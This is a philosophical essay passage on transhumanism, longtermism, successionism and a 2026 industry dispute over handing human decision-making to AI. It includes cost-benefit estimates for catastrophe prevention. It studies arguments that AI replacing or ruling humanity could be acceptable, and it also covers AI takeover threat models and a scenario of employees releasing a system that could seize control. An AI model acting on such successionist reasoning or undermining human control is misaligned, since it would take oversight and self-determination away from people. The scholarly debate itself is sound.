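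Jecker and colleagues repeat the charge that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, rests on utilitarian principles that conflict with social justice. That charge has some force against the total view, but less against Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty, which they wrote for non-utilitarians. A defender of justice who rejects their argument has to show that one of its conditions is not met.

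The most promising argument for prioritizing people alive now is that people have a right to a minimally good life. Leaving them below that level when we could help would then violate a serious constraint, even if we didn't cause their situation. This would block deontic longtermism until everyone had reached the minimum. Future people could have the same right, but the possibility that someone will fall below the minimum in 10,000 years is a weaker reason to act than the fact that someone is below it today. But this right doesn't favor work on AI in particular. People at risk of malaria have it too, and at $4,000 per life saved, bednets might well be the best way to respect it.

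If justice is about responsibility as well as need, it gives a special reason to address AI's present harms. Whoever causes an injury, or profits from it, normally has a duty to stop and to repair the damage. If the attorneys general are right, OpenAI has that duty and can't meet it by funding malaria charities or research on superintelligence. The foundation has no such duty, because it didn't cause the harm. If courts made companies test their chatbots and compensate the people they injure, the foundation would have less reason to spend its $1 million on testing chatbots for dangerous medical advice.

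## The transhumanist case for a post-human future

Greaves and MacAskill assume in their figures that future lives will be worth living, but not that they will be better than ours. Transhumanists think they could be far better. Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that transhumanists believe people should develop and use technologies that enhance them. These technologies might let people live indefinitely, gain a new sense such as echolocation, or acquire a great mathematician's skill. If transhumanists are right, the future is worth more than the same number of ordinary lives would be, and some people alive now might share in it.

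### What makes a being post-human

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a post-human by what it can do rather than by its species or its body. A post-human has at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds anything a present human can reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities:

- Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive.
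- Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as those for music, humor and mathematics.
- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

A person can be post-human by far exceeding the human range in just one capacity. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed in full vigor for 500 years would qualify. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, does not, because she had lost much of the vigor of her twenties, even though she stayed in fairly good health until close to her death.

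Bostrom argues that some possible post-human lives would be very good, and that becoming post-human could be good for most people alive now. He grants that other post-human lives would be wretched. He sets aside whether the technology is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so a reader could accept both claims and still oppose every actual enhancement project as too dangerous or too unequal.

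### Why such lives might be very good

Bostrom first imagines changes that hardly anyone would refuse. Your bad knee heals, you remember names, difficult books begin to make sense, and you feel more warmth toward the people you love. You pass the human limit only later. At 170 you feel stronger than ever, and you and your friends share thoughts that no unenhanced person could have.

Bostrom then argues that people already value each of the three capacities. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But 64% said yes when later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a mind game and the second as a real choice. In another study, 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 were asked whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent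 health. About 41% would not give up any time, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. These results are good evidence that old people want to go on living, but little evidence of what anyone would want at age 500.

Bostrom also suggests that cognitive ability, unlike money, may not matter less the more of it a person has. An extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and that gifted people may simply have started out with a stronger desire to improve. Still, if greater ability keeps making life better up to the level of the most gifted people alive, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefit stopped exactly there.

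There may be emotions whose value we can't appreciate, just as children can't see why romantic love matters so much to adults. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and says that so much land probably contains great riches. Similarly, the range of possible post-human lives is so much larger than the range of human ones that it would be surprising if the best lives were all human. This makes it plausible that some post-human lives would be very good. But others would be bad, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that people would find the good ones first.

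A very capable civilization might also leave its members with nothing they need to do. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Machines do all the jobs, and they also make many leisure activities unnecessary. People have little reason to train for fitness if a pill works as well, or to practice an instrument if a device can install the skill. Bostrom thinks much of value would remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves or take on for one another. People who get most of their satisfaction from being needed may still feel worse off.

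### How the vision joins longtermism

On the total view, a post-human future is better than a human one if it contains more well-being. Longer lives alone don't guarantee more well-being. Suppose the Earth supports ten billion people at a time for a million years. If each person lives longer, fewer people will live during that period, but the total number of years lived will be the same, so total well-being will increase only if those years are better on average.

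| | Number of lives | Well-being per life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of 100 years | 10¹⁴ | 80 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Lives of 1,000 years, with each year as good as today | 10¹³ | 800 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Lives of 1,000 years, with each year ten times as good | 10¹³ | 8,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

If people on a full planet live ten times as long, only a tenth as many can live over the same period, so total wellbeing stays the same. It rises only if each year of life gets better or if more beings can exist at once. Digital minds might allow both.

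The vision also broadens what counts as a catastrophe. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) explains that Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If the last row of the table describes that potential, a humanity that lives contentedly for a million years without changing would lose 90% of it. Bostrom accepted something close to this in 2013, when he wrote that permanently ruling out such a transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. Many people who fear extinction would not expect that term to cover a million years of ordinary happiness.

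The philosopher Émile Torres thinks this idea has shaped the whole field of AI safety. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, recalls that in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed broad moratoria on dangerous technologies. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky could not accept this, because a world without the technology would never reach a post-human utopia. According to Torres, an "aligned" superintelligence originally meant one that would bring about this utopia, so the field's traditional aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist".

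Torres is right that a permanent ban on superintelligence might be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A pause would not be, because Bostrom's own calculations imply that even a very long delay would lose little of the future's value. His definition also doesn't specify what humanity's potential is, so someone who thinks it consists of free and healthy human communities on Earth can use the same definition and fear the same AI takeover.

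### Becoming post-human and creating post-humans

*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) makes the case in a letter to the reader from "Your Possible Future Self". This future self urges the reader to defeat aging and disease, expand the mind, and raise well-being, three changes that match the three capacities. It claims to speak for the possible futures of people alive now and of children not yet born, and for artificial persons whom humans might one day create. All of them ask for help to "come into existence".

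That plea conflates two requests, to enhance people who already exist and to create new ones. A person who becomes post-human gets a longer and better life, but creating a billion artificial persons would not benefit anyone alive now, except perhaps by giving them good company. On a person-affecting view, only the enhancement is an improvement. Interventions involving unborn children could fall into either category. Treating a child who will exist anyway benefits that child, while choosing one embryo over another produces a different child and raises the non-identity problem again.

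If all eight billion people alive now lived for 1,000 years at the level in the last row of the table, their combined well-being would be 6.4 × 10¹³, or 0.08% of the total for that future. Nearly all the value that a longtermist sees in the post-human future therefore belongs to beings who don't exist yet. But the 0.08% is what matters to people alive now, and they will miss it if they die before the technology arrives, so they have a reason to want the technology soon that the longtermist hardly shares.

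### Whether the enhanced person would still be you

An existing person benefits from becoming post-human only if they survive the change. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life. It doesn't follow that Bloggs should want to turn into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, and might not survive to enjoy the improvement.

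Bostrom replies that a person can be enhanced without ceasing to exist. Suppose a scientist will permanently stop your body from aging while you sleep tonight. You might worry that the treatment will fail and kill you, but not that its success would end your existence. Changes to the mind are harder to judge. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if the changes happen gradually, you freely choose each step, and you gain new abilities without losing the old ones or the chance to use them. It also helps if you keep your memories and many of your desires and relationships, and if you can see the change as part of your life story.

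Bostrom's main comparison is with growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant, yet nobody thinks maturing is a misfortune for the child. The bioethicist Walter Glannon had argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because the links of memory and intention that make someone the same person over time would not last that long. Bostrom answers that by this standard it would also be bad for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children make no plans for middle age.

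The comparison counters the view that a large enough change always amounts to death, but it works less well for an adult with a marriage and a vocation, because an infant has neither to lose. Bostrom concedes that if Bloggs is deeply committed to his wife, and one of her central wishes is that he stay human, becoming post-human could be bad for him overall. His conditions also require gradual change, which excludes some of the most dramatic possibilities, such as a superintelligence remaking someone in an afternoon. There is a further problem with the letter's suggestion that people will move their minds to "more durable media". If a machine copied Bloggs's mind and he woke up next to the copy, the copy's long life would do him little good.

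### Whether it would be good by human standards

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that a larger improvement in an ability can be worth less to us than a smaller one. A marathon interests us partly because we can imagine running it and have some idea of how hard it is. A being that covered the distance in five minutes without getting tired would be faster, but it would lack much of what we admire in a human runner.

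Agar also thinks radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judge their lives. Afterward, they might look back on their old friendships and achievements the way an adult looks back on winning a game at age four. They would probably be glad they had changed, but that wouldn't show the change was good for them, since people who join cults are often glad too.

This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, which relies on the judgment of people who already have more of a given capacity. A healthy 90-year-old who wants another year shares most of our values, but a 900-year-old with emotions we have never felt might not. Bostrom can reply that wider experience usually improves judgment, since a child who sees no point in romantic love is missing something. He mentions a theory on which something is valuable for you if you would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and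 acquainted with it.

So the dispute depends on whether the enhanced person has learned something or has just acquired different tastes. Reversible changes could provide some evidence. Someone who tried post-human hearing for a week and then returned to normal could compare the two, although they might not remember the experience very well. Until such evidence exists, Agar's argument gives people a good reason to prefer small steps. It has less force against creating new post-humans, who would have no human standards to lose and who account for almost all of the future value that longtermists count.

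### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a conservatism that favors keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something of greater value. His view doesn't depend on human nature being especially good. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, suppose that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the rare material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that he should not, because treating *David* as replaceable by something more beautiful fails to value the statue itself. People can also value a thing because of its relation to them, as a bride does when she keeps her wedding dress.

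Cohen applied this to human beings. He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, perhaps not even envy, because they help make us the creatures we cherish. On this view, it doesn't matter that human nature is an accident of evolution. If evolution had made us differently, we would have had reason to keep that nature instead.

Pugh and his coauthors think the argument supports only a limited objection to enhancement. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias and held that justice always takes priority over it. Some enhancements also conserve what we value. In one of their examples, Edward takes drugs that stop his aging and give him another 30 years, which conserves Edward himself. Cohen wanted his Oxford college, All Souls, to keep its identity, but not necessarily to stay exactly as it was. The college could install plumbing without losing that identity,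 but it could not build a glass tower in the middle of the main quad.

They also point out that Cohen's reasoning favors extending existing people's lives over replacing those people with a new generation. His conservatism therefore supports much of what Bostrom wants for people alive now and counts against creating post-humans at their expense. It is one of the few arguments for putting present people first that don't rely on giving later well-being less weight.

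Other philosophers explain Cohen's examples in ways that make the bias easier to outweigh. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants the best outcome can treat historical significance as valuable in itself, such as the five centuries of admiration that *David* has and *Eve* would lack. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the bias to psychological attachment, since it hurts to lose things that have become part of our lives. Both explanations treat the destruction of an existing thing as one more loss to weigh, and a loss of ordinary size would rarely change a calculation that involves 8 × 10¹⁶ units of well-being. But a longtermist may not have to outweigh the bias at all, because post-humans who settle other planets and leave humans in peace need not destroy anything. Cohen's objection therefore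 applies mainly to futures in which new beings take our place.

Cohen briefly considers the idea that we must accept some things as given. Pope Leo XIV applies a religious form of this idea to AI in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). In a chapter on technology and dominance, he addresses transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives". He discusses them under the heading of what must not be lost, along with the limits, heart and grandeur of the human person. He then discusses what he calls the authentic "more than human", which he associates with grace and Christian humanism.

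That phrase suggests that Pope Leo and the transhumanists agree on more than one might expect. Bostrom observes that many religious people look forward to a radical transformation after death and think it will be very good for them. Leo can share that hope while denying that engineers could fulfill it. His appeal to grace will persuade few people outside his faith. A secular defender of limits has to say which ones we should accept, and lifespan is an awkward choice because for most of history most people died before 40.

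### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and in several countries it led to forced sterilization. In a 2024 paper, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Torres argued that its ideals survive in today's race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper as an account of how AGI became a dominant goal. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, links the movement to racism, ableism and other attitudes that drove past eugenicists.

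Some evidence connects transhumanism to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children, though he expected other developments to make the issue irrelevant. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, adds that the movement relies on eugenicists' ideas about IQ. It argues that the movement promises a utopia that will free all of humanity, but that this utopia has no real place for Black and marginalized people.

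The history doesn't show that the ideal is mistaken. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces the ideal much further back, finding the desire for new capacities in ancient burials and religious writings. We can't learn from either origin whether another century of good health would be good for someone. Bostrom also distinguishes how well a life goes from the moral status of the person living it, and assumes that humans and post-humans would have equal status. In his essay *Transhumanist Values*, he wants everyone to have access to enhancement and to decide for themselves whether to use it, and forced sterilization violates both principles.

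Individual choice doesn't completely remove the worry. If most parents chose whatever traits employers reward, prejudice could shape the next generation without any official ordering it. Bostrom's two claims about the value of post-human lives don't cover such social consequences of enhancement.

Critics can also question whether greater capacities improve lives as much as transhumanists suppose. Bostrom reports that many able-bodied people think life would not be worth living if they became paraplegic, while most paraplegic people find their lives worth living. He uses this to show that the best judges of a life are those who live it. It also shows how badly outsiders can overestimate the importance of a capacity, and people may be making the same mistake about capacities that nobody has yet. A paraplegic person can enjoy life and still want to walk, but this evidence is a reason to distrust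 any assumption that post-human years would be ten times as good as ours.

Brennan doubts that the TESCREAL label is informative. People can hold some of the beliefs it covers without holding the others. Someone can want to live for 500 years without caring about the year 5000, and Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives includes no post-humans. A fault in one of the seven movements is therefore not automatically a fault in the others. Longtermism is more closely tied to transhumanism in the largest estimates of future lives, which depend on digital minds.

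Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific task by checking how well it performs that task, but can't properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI. This practical objection doesn't depend on the intellectual origins of AGI. If it is right, people who hope for a post-human future have as much reason to worry as people who fear one.

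## Whether AI successors could take humanity's place

Most transhumanists want people to become post-human or to have post-human descendants. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, even if no human being were left, enhanced or otherwise. The argument for it starts from premises that many longtermists accept:

1. Well-being matters equally, whoever has it.
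2. AI systems may come to have well-being.
3. They could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources.
4. So a future of flourishing AI systems without humans could be better than a future like ours.

The last step also depends on something like the total view, on which more well-being makes an outcome better. The conclusion is only about value, so someone could accept it and still think it would be monstrous to kill eight billion people to bring about such a future.

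### Minds that gain more from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give the fullest case that AI systems could use resources better than we do. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. This is a more neutral name for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everyone to it.

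A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Engineers might also make digital minds feel better than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans more intense pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Designers could make a digital mind's joys as strong as our worst agonies. If each month of digital life held ten times as much well-being as a human month, the same energy would produce 1,200 times as much well-being.

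Other ways digital minds could have more well-being than humans depend on what well-being is. If it consists in getting what you want, a mind built to wish only that at least fourteen stars exist would be doing well. Many people would deny that this mind has a good life. But digital minds might also have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements than we do, so most theories of well-being leave room for super-beneficiaries of some kind.

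*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single digital mind might gain more from a resource than any human could, or many digital minds might gain more together even if each gains no more than a human would. The difference matters to contractualists, who refuse to add up small claims across people. They could resist the claims of a trillion ordinary digital minds but would find it harder to resist the claim of a single mind if it were stronger than any human's.

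On a person-affecting view, nobody has a reason to create super-beneficiaries for their own sake. But once they exist, their interests count too. Shulman and Bostrom write that a simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful to them.

Ordinary political principles also cause problems. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income and digital minds could copy themselves in minutes, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, and digital voters would control every election. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, because we would accept similar limits on ourselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict it.

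Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could also do very well, because if digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the whole world produces now. It would be hard to make this arrangement last when one side is far more numerous and capable. They suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it, though they recognize that designing minds to consent raises its own ethical problem.

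### Who accepts the conclusion

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, collects remarks by several successionists in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). When Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, was asked about AI causing human extinction, he said that if humans really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and we should not resist it. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" and argued to Elon Musk that AI should replace humans.

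Hendrycks counts both men as accelerationists, who value intelligence, complexity and energy use more than well-being. They therefore reach a similar conclusion without the argument above. Sutton's appeal to inevitability adds little, since an inevitable outcome can still be bad.

Others reject the premise that AI could have well-being. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. If he was right, even a galaxy full of AI systems that sounded happy would contain no well-being. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but nobody has shown whether it could. Permanently replacing humanity with AI would therefore risk a future without well-being.

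The disagreement is easy to miss because people use "human" differently. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. Hendrycks reports that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", which threatens all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", which threatens humans. Two people who both want to prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about whether replacing humans with happy machines would count as human extinction.

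### What a takeover would probably produce

Even someone who accepts the whole argument has reason to prevent an AI takeover. A misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals its training happened to give it, and those goals might not include anyone's well-being. It might fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, or with digital workers who suffer.

The value of the foundation's control project depends heavily on this. If a takeover would leave nothing of value, the project saves a million future lives in expectation. If there is a 10% chance that the AI systems would build a civilization as good as ours, the figure falls only to 900,000. But if there is a 10% chance that their civilization would be a hundred times as good, a takeover is worth ten human futures on average, and the project does as much harm as losing nine million lives.

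That calculation assumes that people who stay in control would never create such a civilization themselves. If they have a 20% chance of doing so, the project is again worth nearly 11 million lives. A successionist should therefore support the project if people are more likely than a misaligned AI to fill the future with flourishing minds. That seems likely, since people could do it on purpose. It is less likely if people who stayed in control would refuse to create digital minds or would exploit them.

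### Utilitarians inside AI companies

Hendrycks thinks the argument is already a practical danger because many people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean that way. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% think AI will be fitter to survive and that we should accept this.

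Hendrycks also describes links between AI companies and effective altruism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with a founder of two of the movement's central organizations, who now works at Anthropic. Hendrycks says effective altruists also hold leading alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He quotes two people who have worked at Forethought. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

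This is weak evidence that people at AI companies would risk extinction for the sake of AI well-being. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates, and friendships don't show what anyone thinks about human extinction. Forethought is not an AI company. Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, as Hendrycks acknowledges, not with democracy. Many effective altruists have also spent their careers trying to prevent extinction, which suggests they would not be content to see it happen.

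Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but his argument doesn't depend on their doing so. Suppose voters decide to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Employees who think AI would govern better might see this as a harmful lock-in and release a system that could take control, accepting some risk that humanity would die out. The point about misaligned AI doesn't fully answer this worry, because the employees would believe the system had good values. But they could easily be wrong about its values, and a utilitarian who took that seriously would have a strong reason not to release it.

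Hendrycks treats the replacement of humans as a reason to reject impartial concern for well-being, but an unwelcome conclusion may be true. Impartial concern also implied that slavery was wrong, which slave owners would not have welcomed. The comparison is limited because abolition didn't require slave owners to die out. Most people's horror at human extinction is also some evidence against a theory that implies it should happen. But a person can believe that well-being matters equally and still reject replacement for other reasons, such as everyone's right not to be killed.

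Hendrycks is more convincing when he objects that a small group should not gamble with everyone's lives based on values most people reject. A utilitarian could agree with that. His remedy is for the US government to block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. This is harder to accept because it would have officials judge employees by their moral philosophy as well as by what they do.

### Taking humanity's side

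The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined that wise and benevolent aliens arrive, study us, and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might be persuaded by the aliens' reasons and help them. Williams thought the question by then would be which side you are on, and that a human could properly answer "ours" without first proving that humans are more valuable.

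He thought that nothing matters to the universe, so his defense does not assume that humans matter more to it. He also thought that we judge importance from a human point of view because we have no other. On this view, a successionist who ranks futures by total well-being, regardless of who has it, relies on a standpoint that nobody occupies.

Shulman and Bostrom cite Williams for the idea that a species may favor its own members over equally deserving outsiders. They ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Williams answered that kind of comparison by arguing that racists usually felt they had to claim something further about the people they excluded, such as lower intelligence, and that these claims were false. He thought people who rescue a stranger because she is a human being don't need a further claim.

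That answer shows a difference in how people reason, but it doesn't settle whether the preference is fair. A digital mind that could think and suffer exactly as we do would have a reasonable complaint if we ignored its pain because of what it was made of. Williams's case is more convincing where our survival is at stake. People may refuse to make way for happier beings, but that doesn't entitle them to torture those beings. Even then, if being human is a good reason for the loyalty to humans that he defends, being an AI could be an equally good reason for loyalty to AI.

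### Weighting others by shared identity

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, looks for a form of partiality that humans and AI systems could share. He treats a person's identity as a pattern of memories, values, relationships and projects, parts of which other people carry. Your spouse may hold years of private history that exists nowhere else. An agent u should then judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, weighted by how much of u's pattern each of them carries:

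S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the well-being of individual i, and c(i) is i's connectedness to the agent. An egoist sets c(i) to 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to the same value for everyone. Hendrycks's preferred version splits the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who carries it, so a memory that only two people share counts for much more than a language that a billion people speak.

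A community has a pattern too, made up of its laws, history and relationships, and Hendrycks thinks public officials should protect it. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster. A utilitarian might have to agree if the machine's bliss were great enough. An eigenist mayor would refuse, because the machine has no part in the city's life. Hendrycks also uses connectedness to argue against longtermism. Our pattern fades as each generation passes it on, so people a million years from now would count for very little, even without a discount rate.

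He gives a proof that adding vast numbers of barely happy strangers makes things worse for a community. The newcomers share only generic traits with it, such as its language, so their combined weight is capped no matter how many there are. They also take some of the credit for those traits from happier people.

But the proof requires the newcomers to be less happy than the existing members, and the successionist argument is about much happier beings. Suppose the humans in a community have a well-being of 80, which gives the community a score of 80. AI systems that learned from its books and records share 10% of its pattern and have a well-being of 8,000. If they replaced everyone, the score would be 10% of 8,000, or 800. If they lived alongside the humans and greatly outnumbered them, the score would be 872. Eigenism therefore ranks keeping humans alive alongside the AI systems highest, but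 it ranks replacement above a future with humans alone unless the successors share less than 1% of the pattern. Since developers train AI on human writing, it isn't obvious that the successors would share so little.

Critics object that the theory licenses bias toward people like oneself. Hendrycks's own estimates for a typical person show why:

| | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|
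| The person | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| An only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| A close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| The family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 300 million strangers from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| 7.8 billion foreign strangers | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

The dog has more than three-quarters the weight of all the foreigners combined, and a stranger from the same culture has about twelve times the weight of a foreign one. The AI companion has about ten times the weight of all 8.1 billion strangers together. If each stood to lose the same amount of well-being, then under the formula this person should save the companion, which is an odd result for a theory meant to protect humanity from AI.

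Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative. He denies that eigenism is classic tribalism, because traits such as race are so widely shared that having one in common gives almost no reason to care about someone. He also appeals to norms of cooperation that forbid harming strangers, but these norms do less for strangers who need help. When both people in need are strangers, the weights are tiny, so even a slightly higher weight for the one more like you could decide whom to save.

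### The public dispute of November 2026

People can hand power to AI without wanting it to replace them, and AI executives argued about this publicly in November 2026. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans as the main force in society. People hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, he said, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. He urged his audience to reject it. OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on November 18, with a note that the views were his own.

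*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an unnamed person who builds AI at a large company. This person expected a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The reasoning she describes, which resembles the case for self-driving cars, is that if AI prevents disasters better than any person could, refusing to let it decide may be irrational or even unethical.

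Mills also cited Amodei's remark in February that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and a 2024 essay in which he raised the possibility of an economy where AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. She noted that he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

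Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe humans should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and argued that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

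Most of what Amodei said earlier fits this distinction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around, and notes that his reply did not address such remarks. According to Mills's report, he was describing AI taking the professor's role in supervising research. The idea of AI distributing resources is closer to governing, but he offered it only as one possibility. His denial doesn't contradict the report about employees, since he was speaking for himself. Outsiders can't check how many of Anthropic's staff hold the view, because the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

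Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that we should not accept one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea terrible. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. All of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, so each executive had a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

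The distinction between governing and completing a task may be hard to maintain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Officials could then keep their legal authority while approving decisions they couldn't judge. Amodei sees a similar danger in letting AI build its own successors, because their abilities might grow faster than people could control. He wrote that this may need limits but didn't specify where they should be.

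## What the interests of people alive today recommend about AI

A government that cares only about its living citizens, and gives no weight to future generations or digital minds, still has to decide what to do about superintelligence, which could kill all of those citizens or cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most of them. It has reason to spend heavily on preventing the deaths superintelligence could cause, but also to develop it quickly so that the cures arrive in time.

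### What prevention is worth to living people

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for prevention with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. (This treats every existential catastrophe from AI as a mass killing, although people might survive a takeover.)

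Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year program that would cost the US less than $400 billion and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. The program lowers each American's chance of dying by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
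3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
4. Americans alive now would get about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion.

So the program is worth its cost even to Americans who care only about themselves. But this result depends on the figure of 0.1 points, a judgment nobody can test. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate. If the true figure is below about 0.08, the benefit to Americans alive now doesn't cover the cost.

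Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI. That $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000.

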